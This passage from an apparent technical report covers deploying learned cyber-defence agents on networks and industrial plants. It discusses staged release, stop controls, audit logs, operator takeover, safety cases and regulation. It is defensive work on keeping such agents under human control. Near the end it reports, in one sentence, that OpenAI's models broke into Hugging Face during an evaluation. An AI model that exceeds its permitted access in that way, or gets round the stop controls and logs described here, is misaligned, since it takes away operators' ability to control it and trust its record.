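When the attacker changed from one script to the other mid-episode, the check raised an alarm at the next step. With the automatic restore, each episode had at most two unfamiliar steps. Without it, the network stayed in unfamiliar states even after the tree had switched to the right policy. But the check would miss a new attack made up entirely of familiar steps, and the researchers tested it only in simulation.

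*Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) extends the tree with neural networks that infer the attacker's last move from the defender's observations and actions. The paper reports high accuracy, but the training used the simulator's record of the attacker's true actions, which isn't available on a real computer network.

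### Retraining when attackers gain new abilities

A defender that detects an unfamiliar attack still has to learn how to stop it. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) address this problem in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*. They gave the attacker on the office network two new abilities, flooding machines with traffic and exploiting them with a 10 per cent chance of detection instead of 95 per cent.

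Here the behaviour tree guides the attacker's training by rewarding it for each stage of a plan, such as flooding three machines, breaking into the servers and then disrupting the critical one. The researchers train the attacker with PPO against a fixed defender, then retrain the defender against that attacker and the two original scripts.

With both new abilities, the attacker disrupted the critical server in 63 per cent of steps against KEEP, the graph-based defender. Retraining KEEP reduced this to zero and raised its average score from −894.1 to −39.7. Its scores against the original scripts fell slightly, from −14.9 to −21.2 and from −16.8 to −18.8. When the attacker had only the stealthy exploit, retraining cut the attacker's success from 71 to 8 per cent.

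KEEP faced the same learned attacker in training and in the test, so the results don't show how it would do against a new attacker trained to beat the retrained version. The method also needs an expert to write the tree and to know which abilities the attacker has gained. All retraining happens offline, so the defender still needs run-time limits in the meantime.

### The fallback has to be safe too

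Shutting the inlet valve prevents an overflow, but it can leave the next stage of the plant without water. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most such filters for vehicles focus on immediate dangers such as collisions and don't check whether the vehicle can still complete its task. The tank's owner could add a minimum level downstream as a second limit. The two limits may conflict, so someone has to decide in advance which takes priority.

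On a network under attack, there may be no safe fallback. If the defender does nothing, the intruder can keep working, but restoring the critical server may stop the factory. An intruder who discovers that unusual behaviour triggers a restore can cause one on purpose. The fallback therefore needs the same caps and prohibitions as the agent. For a user machine, it might be an automatic restore, limited to a fixed number per hour. For the critical server, it is usually better to block new outside connections and call an analyst, if the factory can run without them.

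## Moving from the simulator to real equipment

Run-time limits reduce the harm an agent can do on a real system, but they don't make it a good defender. The largest public attempt to move learned network defenders out of simulators is the British military programme ARCD, which ran from 2021 to March 2025. Frazer-Nash placed over 100 contracts for it and funded more than £20 million of work. Just under £10 million went to 33 projects on responding to attacks and recovering from them.

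### The British trials

The most detailed figures come from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (2024), which introduces a simulator of a ship's platform management system, the computers and controllers that run its machinery. The attacker either spreads at random or heads for a chosen target. Several agents share the defence and can contain an infected machine, remove the infection or return the machine to service. They won over 95 per cent of episodes when they received only 75 per cent of the alerts, and they still found successful strategies when half of their actions failed. A single agent defending the whole system rarely won.

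Losing a quarter of the alerts is a fairly small handicap if the simulator drops them at random. If an intrusion sets off three alerts, the chance of losing all three is $0.25^3$, or 1.6 per cent. A real monitoring tool that doesn't recognise an attack will probably miss all three, so a harder test would remove every alert for one type of attack.

The Virtual Incident Response Agent (VIRA), from the security company Exalens, was tested against a live attack on a physical testbed that included sensors, a small robot, servers and laptops. VIRA blocked the hidden channel that the attacker set up to control a compromised machine, imposed a broader block when that machine began scanning the network, and blocked an attempt to guess a login password. The researchers judged these responses comparable to a human defender's. The trial is good evidence that the whole chain, from alert to blocked connection,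 can work outside a simulator, but one attack is too few to estimate how often it would work or how often VIRA would cut off legitimate traffic.

The engineering company BMT later moved agents of the kind trained on the simulated ship to Dstl's proxy for a Royal Navy platform management system. The proxy has real controllers, operator screens and software. Dstl wrote software that translates between the agents and the equipment to reduce the simulator-to-real gap, which comes from errors in both the simulated network and how designers model the task. This software needs testing as carefully as the agents do, because a translation error could send a correct decision to the wrong machine. Frazer-Nash believes the deployment was a world first for military industrial control systems, but gives no success rate. Much of the work was classified and took place at Dstl's Porton Down site, and this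 secrecy may explain the lack of figures.

VIRA's next platform was an experimental drone. Engineers connected the drone's hardware to a simulator to record network traffic for training, then began field trials. The first trials established that VIRA could work with the drone's systems, which is much less demanding than stopping an attack in flight. The team planned a final demonstration for January 2025.

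QinetiQ evaluated agents that other companies had trained, although it had developed the test environments. It compared the agents in the PrimAITE simulator and then tested the best one in PalisAIDE, a more realistic virtual network. Both environments represented a military communications network with two kinds of attacker and a range of users. QinetiQ measured whether those users could complete four mission objectives. It ran the network without attacks or a defender, then with attacks. It also checked what the defender did when there were no attacks, which matters because a defender spends most of its time on a network that isn't under attack.

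QinetiQ's April 2025 account, which gives no scores, reports that differences in how the two environments were set up contributed to a simulator-to-real gap, and that more varied training could make the agents more robust.

In August 2024 the programme's researchers acknowledged that most of their work was still in simulators and that the largest network their trained agents had successfully defended had about twenty machines. Real networks can have hundreds or thousands. Most projects had also used no more than five network layouts or attackers, and their agents had become too specialised in those.

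The accounts published after the programme ended add few new figures. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (May 2025) repeats the "world-first" description and adds that military users had tried prototypes with different levels of autonomy. BMT's web page *IPMSRL* presents the ship simulator as a tool for early-stage prototyping. The programme therefore provides good evidence that engineers can connect learned defenders to real equipment, but very little evidence of how well those defenders protect it.

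### Why an agent fails on a different network

An agent trained on 16 machines often can't run on 17 at all. Suppose its input has two bits for each machine, one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious connection. The first layer of its neural network computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of 32 bits, $W$ is a table of weights with 32 columns and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants. A seventeenth machine makes $x$ 34 bits long, and $W$ has no columns for the extra two. The output layer has the same problem, because it produces scores only for actions on the original 16 machines.

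Leaving spare places in the input for new machines doesn't solve this. Training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The input from an empty place is always zero, so its weights stay at their random starting values. When a new machine fills that place, its alerts pass through untrained weights.

If the new network is the same size but has a different layout, the failure is less obvious because the agent still runs. If machine 7 was the payroll server in training but is a laptop on the new network, the agent may protect the laptop and neglect the payroll server.

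Graph-based policies such as KEEP avoid both problems by applying the same weights to every machine. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, added a similar step to an ordinary PPO agent. Their design, Topological Extensions for Reinforcement Learning Agents (TERLA), summarises each machine and then adds up the summaries:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_\theta(x_i, N_i)$$

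Here $x_i$ holds the alerts on machine $i$, $N_i$ is information from the parts of the graph connected to it, and $f_\theta$ is a trained function that all $n$ machines share. The result $z$ has 70 numbers whether there are 16 machines or 48, so the policy that takes it as input can stay the same size.

TERLA's list of actions also has a fixed length. The policy can do nothing, check the least suspicious machine for malware, or act on the most suspicious machine by evicting the attacker, restoring the machine or placing a decoy on it. Ordinary code then works out which machine the action applies to. Machines with alerts for both a suspicious process and a suspicious connection rank as most suspicious, followed by those with only a process alert and then those with only a connection alert.

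Dudman and Bull tested TERLA on CAGE 4, where five agents defend parts of a network, over 100 episodes.

| Defenders | Average score | Standard deviation | Reduction in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6,650 | 1,420 | 0% |
| PPO agents with TERLA's reward and its check for busy agents | −6,300 | 940 | 5% |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 1,049 | 23% |
| Ordinary PPO agents | −2,825 | 912 | 58% |
| TERLA agents trained separately | −2,773 | 917 | 58% |
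| One TERLA agent copied to all five positions | −2,048 | 799 | 69% |

The copied agent beat the ordinary PPO agents by 777 points, over six times the standard error of the difference, so chance in the test episodes doesn't explain its lead. Both versions of TERLA acted in 6 to 7 per cent of steps, compared with about a third for ordinary PPO. On a real network, fewer actions would probably mean less disruption.

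These results are limited evidence of generalisation. The copied agent had trained in all five positions, so the test shows that one policy can defend groups of 16 and 48 machines. It doesn't show whether the policy can defend a group of a size it never trained on. Dudman and Bull also didn't test the targeting code without the graph, so that code may account for much of the gain. TERLA is far from the best defender on this task, since KEEP loses about a tenth as many points.

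The British programme has more direct tests on unfamiliar networks. In one project, several agents acted locally and shared what they had inferred about the attack. Frazer-Nash reports that agents trained on a network of nine machines won 88.4 per cent of episodes on a network of 50. Fifty is well above the twenty machines the programme's researchers cited, but this was an early result in Yawning Titan, which simulates machines very simply. Another team trained agents on 60 networks generated with the language model GPT-4 and showed that they could defend 20 others generated the same way. All 80 networks may be alike in ways that an owner's network is not.

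*NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a simulator that generates office and plant networks and reserves some for evaluation. An owner should also test the agent on networks larger than any used in training and on a copy of the network it will defend.

Moving an agent between simulators is harder still, because the observations and actions differ as well. Saika and colleagues studied this with attacking agents, so their results are only indirect evidence about defenders. The policy mentioned earlier, whose win rate fell from 60.5 to 45.2 per cent, used a trained neural network to make the two simulators' observations more alike. The win rate of a policy with only a hand-written translation fell from 99.1 to 47.4 per cent, so its lead over the other policy shrank from 38.6 points to 2.2. On emulated machines, the researchers compared only the mix of actions and left full trials for later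 work.

### Releasing an agent in stages

The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* (2026) similarly argues that testing newer AI models for cyber defence in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of real use. A team can gather the missing evidence safely by increasing an agent's authority in stages, as the operators of the Yokkaichi column did. The table lists suggested requirements for each stage. The owner should set the exact thresholds before each stage begins, so that nobody can adjust them to excuse a disappointing result.

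| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Signs that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | The agent reads all the data correctly, does little on quiet days, and experts accept its first response to past incidents | Misread or missing data, inputs outside the training range, drastic actions on quiet days |
| Silent operation beside the existing system | Months of live data with no unwarranted serious command, timely decisions, good responses to staged attacks | Late decisions, a rise in unfamiliar inputs, any command that would have been dangerous |
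| Advice to an operator | Operators decide better or faster with the advice, and reject wrong advice planted in exercises | Operators approve without checking, or ignore the agent |
| Limited authority | Actions have the intended effect, and every rehearsal of undoing them and taking over succeeds | An unsafe action, a failed rollback, repeated attempts to exceed a cap |
| Wider authority | Separate evidence for each new action and site, including tests against adaptive attackers | Any of the signs for limited authority, or the same error at several sites |

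After a stop, the agent should go back to an earlier stage and stay there until the team has found the cause. A single dangerous command justifies this, even if the average results are excellent.

**Replay** needs few resources, but a recording can't react to the agent. If the agent would have restored a server at step 10, the recording still shows the intruder there at step 11. If the agent has a 90 per cent chance of matching the recorded decision at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of matching all the decisions in a 100-step episode is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003 per cent, so almost no recording shows where the agent's own choices would have led. Replay is much better for finding faults in the connection, such as a tank level in millimetres that the agent reads as centimetres.

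**Silent operation** adds live data, with its delays and missing readings, while the agent's commands go only to a log. If the log contains no unwarranted shutdown in $T$ days, and conditions stay the same, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below

$$\frac{3}{T} \text{ per day}$$

Ninety clean days therefore rule out a rate above about one unwarranted shutdown a month. To rule out more than one a year, the agent would need three clean years of silent running. Few teams will wait that long, so an action this disruptive should still require a safety filter or a person's approval even after a good silent trial.

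**Tools that advise analysts** are already in commercial use for office networks. *Hephaestus* (2026) describes Microsoft's Guided Response, which summarises an incident, finds similar past ones and recommends actions to an analyst. Dudman and Bull recommend trying TERLA as an adviser first, on an emulated network with a real intrusion detector.

Whether an agent's advice helps depends on both the person and the agent, so the fairest test gives the advice to some teams and not others. Blakely, Billings and colleagues describe such an experiment from 2022 in *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, in which three of six teams had a prototype agent. The teams' tasks included monitoring a simulated small power grid. The design is sound, but six teams are very few. There are 20 ways to divide six teams into two groups of three, so even if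 the agent were useless, the three teams with it would have a 1 in 20 chance of taking the top three places.

A high approval rate is poor evidence that an AI assistant's advice is good, because operators may have stopped checking it. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated security team that at first reviewed everything its AI assistant flagged. By the last scenario, the assistant did most routine work by itself. The paper attributes the analysts' growing trust to the assistant's accuracy and explanations, but familiarity can also build trust. Planting a few wrong recommendations in an exercise would help distinguish these two causes.

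**Limited authority** should begin with actions that are easy to undo. An office agent might isolate up to two user machines an hour while analysts are on duty. At the tank, the agent might adjust the valve within 10 per cent of the setting the ordinary controller would use. VIRA's later version has "rules of engagement" that restrict the actions it can select.

**Widening an agent's authority** requires evidence about the new action, however well the agent has handled the old ones. Correctly isolating five hundred laptops is almost no evidence that an agent can correctly isolate a turbine controller, because the alerts, the people affected and the consequences of a mistake are all different.

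### Retraining after a change

A retrained agent can behave very differently from the old version, as the scores of the three retrained copies of KEEP showed. It should therefore go back to replay, even if the old version had wide authority. The stages can be quicker this time, because the new version can run silently beside the old one and the team can concentrate on where their decisions differ. If the old version is still safe to use, the team should keep it ready to reinstall.

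An agent can also become unsafe when the system around it changes. Replacing the tank's valve, updating the rules that generate alerts or adding a new kind of server can all change what the agent's inputs mean. The owner can list such changes in advance and, whenever one happens, return the agent to only giving advice until it passes the earlier tests again.

Whether to adapt the existing agent or train a new one depends on the change. In ARCD, BMT and Applied Data Science Partners compared several methods on the simulated ship. Frazer-Nash reports that one method, Self-Predictive Representations, performed better than PPO on unfamiliar tasks. Networks with memory or attention did not show this robustness to sudden changes. But the more adaptable methods often needed more data than conventional ones when the researchers continued training on the new task. The extra data may be worthwhile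 for a team that expects frequent small changes, while a team that retrains once a year may do better with PPO. The researchers recommend testing whether an existing agent can adapt before training another from scratch.

### What an operator needs to take over

An operator can prevent harm only if there is enough time:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

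Suppose the agent has wrongly left the tank's valve open and the level is rising 5 cm a minute. An alarm sounds when the water is 40 cm below the rim, which leaves eight minutes. If the operator takes three minutes to notice, two to understand the problem and one to shut the valve, the tank doesn't overflow. If the alarm sounds at 25 cm, there are only five minutes and the operator is too late. The team should measure these times in unannounced drills, including at night, because an operator who is expecting a drill will notice the alarm sooner.

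The stop control should cut off the agent's ability to send commands rather than ask it to stop. It also has to work even if the agent has isolated part of the network. Cutting off new commands may not be enough, because earlier ones may still be running. The operator needs a list of the commands in progress, the machines the agent has isolated and the firewall rules it has changed, with a tested way to undo each one.

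To correct the agent without switching it off, an operator needs orders that take priority over its current task. CAGE 4 drops orders sent to busy agents and gives no error message, so an operator could easily think an order had worked when it had not.

In physical systems, a valve may swing sharply when an ordinary controller takes over from the agent. Many ordinary controllers add up past errors and use the total to decide how far to move the valve. If such a controller keeps adding while the agent is in charge, it takes over with a large, outdated correction. Engineers prevent this by making the ordinary controller follow the valve's current position until the handover.

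Explanations help only if operators can use them quickly. BMT and the company Mind Foundry explained the decisions of the ship's defending agents to people who work on cyber incidents by scoring each input's influence. According to Frazer-Nash, participants could use the surrounding information to work out why the agents had acted, but they struggled with negative scores and wanted a higher-level explanation. They relied on the explanations more when they disagreed with the agent, which is also when they would be most likely to take over. A sentence such as "Isolated laptop 12 after it contacted a known criminal server" would probably be more useful to them than a chart of 52 inputs.

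Operators also need practice at running the system without the agent. *Hephaestus* raises the concern that AI assistance may shift control away from operators without their noticing. An owner can check for this by having each team work some shifts without the agent and comparing the team's results with those from before the agent was deployed. If the team has become slower at restoring servers or worse at holding the tank's level, it needs more practice before the owner can rely on it as the fallback.

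## Building the safety case and meeting the rules

Before an agent controls real equipment, its owner should have test results, proofs, logs and drill times. A safety case organises these into an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a falsifiable claim, such as "the tank overflows less than once per million hours", then lists the evidence and explains why it supports the claim. Teams can easily leave out the explanation, because a large collection of test results looks convincing without it.

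A bad safety case can be worse than none. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. Someone outside the team that writes a safety case should therefore try to disprove each step of its argument.

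### A safety case for a pump controller

Suppose a DRL agent sets the speed of the pump that moves water from the plant's first tank to its second. A safety filter lowers the speed whenever the second tank might overflow. A float switch in that tank cuts the pump's power if the water reaches a fixed height. The safety case's main claim is that the agent's pumping causes fewer than one overflow of the second tank per million hours. This claim depends on five smaller ones.

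| Claim | Evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The filter corrects every command that could take the water past the limit | A proof that assumes the pump's highest possible flow | A larger pump, or an inlet missing from the model |
| The correction reaches the pump in time | Timing tests on the installed equipment | An overloaded processor or network |
| The level reading is within 5 cm of the true level (weakest link) | Calibration records and comparison with a second sensor | Drift between calibrations, or a forged reading |
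| The float switch works even if the sensor, filter and network fail | Wiring inspections and monthly tests | A stuck float, or a switch that staff have bypassed |
| Staff recheck these claims after every change | Change records | A change that nobody recorded |

The level reading is the weakest part of the safety case because the proof about the filter assumes the reading is correct. In the earlier example, the water passed the limit because the sensor read half a metre low, even though the filter worked as designed. Calibration records are good evidence about drift but not about forged readings, which are the main reason for the float switch.

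None of the five claims is about the neural network, so retraining it leaves most of the case unchanged. The network matters more for other claims, such as "the next stage never runs short of water."

The list of claims may be incomplete. One way to find gaps is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which the team asks how each command could cause harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends STPA because many risks come from interactions between parts that each work correctly. For example, the command "Stop the pump" could be missing when the second tank is nearly full, arrive too late, end too soon, or arrive when the next stage urgently needs water. The last of these would be easy to miss in a safety case that covers only overflows.

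### Why one failure per million hours takes three million hours to show

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, the team needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing it:

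$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent causes no more than one failure per million hours takes about three million hours of failure-free operation, or 342 years with one pump. A hundred identical pumps running at the same time would need almost three and a half years. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours. Retraining the agent restarts the count, because the earlier hours were recorded with the old weights.

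A simulator can run three million hours of operation in much less time, but those hours count as evidence only if the simulated plant fails in the same ways as the real one. If the simulated pump always stops on command, the run provides no evidence about what happens when a real pump fails to stop.

Splitting the claim makes the numbers more manageable. Suppose the team wants to show that the agent proposes a dangerous speed less than once in 100 hours, that the filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those commands, and that the float switch fails less than once in 100 uses. By the same reasoning, this takes about 300 clean hours, 3,000 dangerous commands that the filter corrects, and 300 successful tests of the switch. If the three fail independently, the overflow rate is below

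$$0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

which is ten times better than the claim requires. Combining three separate 95 per cent limits reduces the overall confidence to about 86 per cent, but the assumption of independence is a bigger problem. A sensor that reads too low makes the agent pump too fast and also misleads the filter, which leaves only the float switch. If the sensor develops such a fault once in 10,000 hours and the switch fails once in 100 uses, this cause alone produces one overflow per million hours. That uses up the whole allowance.

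The calculation doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who chooses when to attack instead of striking at random. Someone who finds a way past the filter and the switch can use it again the next day, or at a hundred plants on the same day. Three million hours without an attack provide no information about how often an attack would succeed.

Counting attacks instead of hours doesn't help much. Ten failed attacks would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 26 per cent of similar attacks succeed, but the eleventh attacker may have learned from the first ten. The safety case therefore needs claims about access rather than a failure rate. For example, it might claim that nobody on the office network can alter the level reading and that no network command can disable the float switch. Penetration tests and wiring inspections can support those claims, but only until someone adds a new connection.

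### Standards and methods for learned components

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that runs continuously, level 1 allows between one and ten dangerous failures per million hours, and each higher level allows a tenth as many. The standard also sets out how engineers should specify, write and review the software. These requirements are difficult to apply to a neural network because no one can review its weights line by line. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

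The standards bodies addressed AI more fully in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that is outside the function but can affect it, and AI that is fully separate from it. The pump agent is in the second category because a worse agent makes the filter intervene more often. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements for products to meet.

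The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a template for the part of a safety case that concerns the network. The team first defines the network's role and turns the system's safety requirements into requirements for the network. It then gathers evidence about data, training, verification and deployment. Each of the six stages has an argument pattern, which the team completes with its own evidence.

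AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, where the data exist before training starts. A DRL agent produces its own data by acting in a simulator, so the safety case also has to cover errors in the simulator and the reward. York researchers adapted the method in 2025 as AMLAS-RL, illustrating it with a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without hitting anything. The example shows how to write the safety argument, but it does not show whether systems built this way have fewer accidents.

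Aviation software standards normally require engineers to trace code back to requirements, but they can't trace a neural network's individual weights in this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed "learning assurance" as a substitute. The applicant defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the data cover them and that the model works on new data, and checks that the version on the aircraft's hardware behaves like the one tested. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this approach. They cover only supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them, so they don't cover a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

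For the pump, the most practical approach is to build both the filter and the switch in line with IEC 61508 and use AMLAS-RL to organise the evidence about the agent. Formal verification can support either part, but only for the properties and conditions it covers.

### Which rules are binding

Much of what governments have published about AI in industrial plants is non-binding advice. The main binding law on AI is the EU's AI Act, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July 2026. Older rules for power grids and nuclear sites also apply to learned components.

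| Text | Binding? | Who it is for | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI in OT, December 2025 | No | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Tests away from the live plant, logs of inputs and outputs, thresholds for returning to non-AI control |
| Guidance on agentic AI, May 2026 | No | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Threat models, ratings of each action's risk, audit logs, human approvals |
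| EU AI Act, on critical infrastructure | Yes, with the high-risk requirements applying from 2 December 2027 | Mainly providers, with some duties for organisations that use the systems | Risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| EASA's proposal, November 2025 | No, as a proposal | Aviation companies | Learning-assurance records |
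| NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards | Yes, in the US | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Records of access, changes and security tests |
| British nuclear site licences | Yes | Licence holders | A safety case |

### The joint guidance

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners has four principles: operators should understand AI, consider whether it suits their OT, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafe practices. The agencies write that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions in OT. How far this applies to a small DRL controller is debatable, but they also warn that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. They hold humans responsible for functional safety.

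The agencies want owners to compare AI with established technology before adopting it. Their fictional example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets include 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, and false alarms must be rare. They also recommend contracts that make suppliers disclose any AI in their products and let the operator disable it. Owners need this disclosure to assess the AI in their safety case.

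CISA and its partners acknowledge that current AI standards are mostly suited to office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. An owner who follows their guidance therefore still has to work out what counts as enough evidence.

The May 2026 guidance comes from agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and mainly concerns agents built on language models. It advises organisations to use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out letting one restore the critical server on the office network, even with good test results. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents should have no write access to logs, because logs that an agent can change are poor evidence of what it did.

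The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that existing security evaluations only partly reflect real use, and that small changes in wording can alter their results. These problems can make reliable validation nearly impossible. A safety case for a language-model agent should therefore rely mainly on limits to the agent's access, with benchmark scores as supporting evidence at most.

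In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still said that agents could be a powerful help to defenders. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and extend an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance improve.

### Which components the EU AI Act covers

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (European Union, 2024). Under the amended definition, a component counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose, and the European Union says that optimisation, convenience or user assistance alone is not a safety function.

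A learned safety filter on the pump would probably qualify as a safety component if an overflow could harm people or property, because the filter's purpose is to prevent overflows. The pump agent is harder to classify. If the provider sells it to save electricity, it has no safety function, but its failure might still endanger property. The owner could argue that the float switch prevents that harm. The European Union's *Recital 55* also describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, which may exclude the pump agent because a plant needs something to control its pump.

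In the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an AI pressure sensor for drinking water is high-risk, but a tool that forecasts electricity demand is not. A detector of anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if a human operator checks its findings. A detector that warns an operator who then decides whether to shut down could fit either description.

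Network-defence systems are mostly outside this category because the recital excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's example is a tool that alerts staff to intrusions and runs separately from the systems that control the grid. By contrast, a system with authority to isolate a turbine controller could stop the turbine by mistake. Its purpose may still be purely cybersecurity, so the exclusion could cover a system that can cause physical harm.

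The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. An owner with a borderline component should record why it did or didn't treat the component as high-risk.

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026 for critical infrastructure and in August 2027 for AI covered by EU product-safety law. The July amendments postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. AI in machinery now falls mainly under the EU's separate machinery regulation, and the Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

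Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An owner who retrains an exempt controller will have to judge whether the new version is a significant change. In engineering terms it can be, since KEEP's retrained copies scored very differently.

Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that EN 18286:2026 is the first harmonised standard for the Act, and that providers that follow it are presumed to meet the requirement for a quality management system. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so following it doesn't establish that a particular pump controller is safe.

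### Electricity and nuclear operators

In the US, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid. Operators of the most important systems have to authorise software changes and, where feasible, test beforehand that a change won't weaken security controls. Installing a retrained agent would probably count as a software change. But the agent could pass the security test and still make dangerous switching decisions, so the operator needs separate evidence about its behaviour.

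British nuclear site licences require operators to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. These cases would have to cover any learned controller that could affect nuclear safety. The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles on AI in 2024, but these are not binding.

### Whether to let a learned component perform the safety function

The main reason to keep learned components out of the safety function is that their reliability is harder to demonstrate. An engineer can inspect a float switch, test it every month and explain each way it might fail. Showing that a neural network is equally reliable could take millions of hours, and retraining it once would make much of that evidence obsolete. If the agent is outside the safety function, its mistakes waste water and electricity but don't flood the plant, as long as the switch works.

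The argument for allowing learned detectors is that fixed limits miss some dangers. A learned detector might recognise a failing pump from its vibration hours before any reading crosses a limit, and excluding it would mean accepting accidents it could have prevented. CISA and its partners themselves say that some modern controllers use small predictive models for tasks such as maintaining a known safe state.

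Letting the detector stop the pump but never override the float switch would provide some of this benefit. The detector can then add protection without removing any, although unnecessary shutdowns carry their own risks. Suppose a group of plants has ten dangerous faults a year and the existing protection misses 1 per cent of them, or one every ten years. A detector that catches half of the missed faults prevents one accident every 20 years. If it also causes one false shutdown a month across the group, there are 240 false shutdowns for each accident prevented. The detector improves safety only if fewer than one in 240 of those shutdowns leads to an equally serious accident.

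Giving the detector this authority may also bring it under the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the European Commission, those rules do not cover a tool that only warns grid operators and is one of several precautions. A provider might therefore sell a warning tool even where an automatic shutdown would be safer.

The case for a learned safety function is stronger when no simple device can do the job. In aircraft collision avoidance, the right response depends on the positions and speeds of both aircraft, and the ACAS Xu networks are small enough for engineers to prove some of their properties. The hazard in a water tank is much simpler, and a float switch can deal with it.
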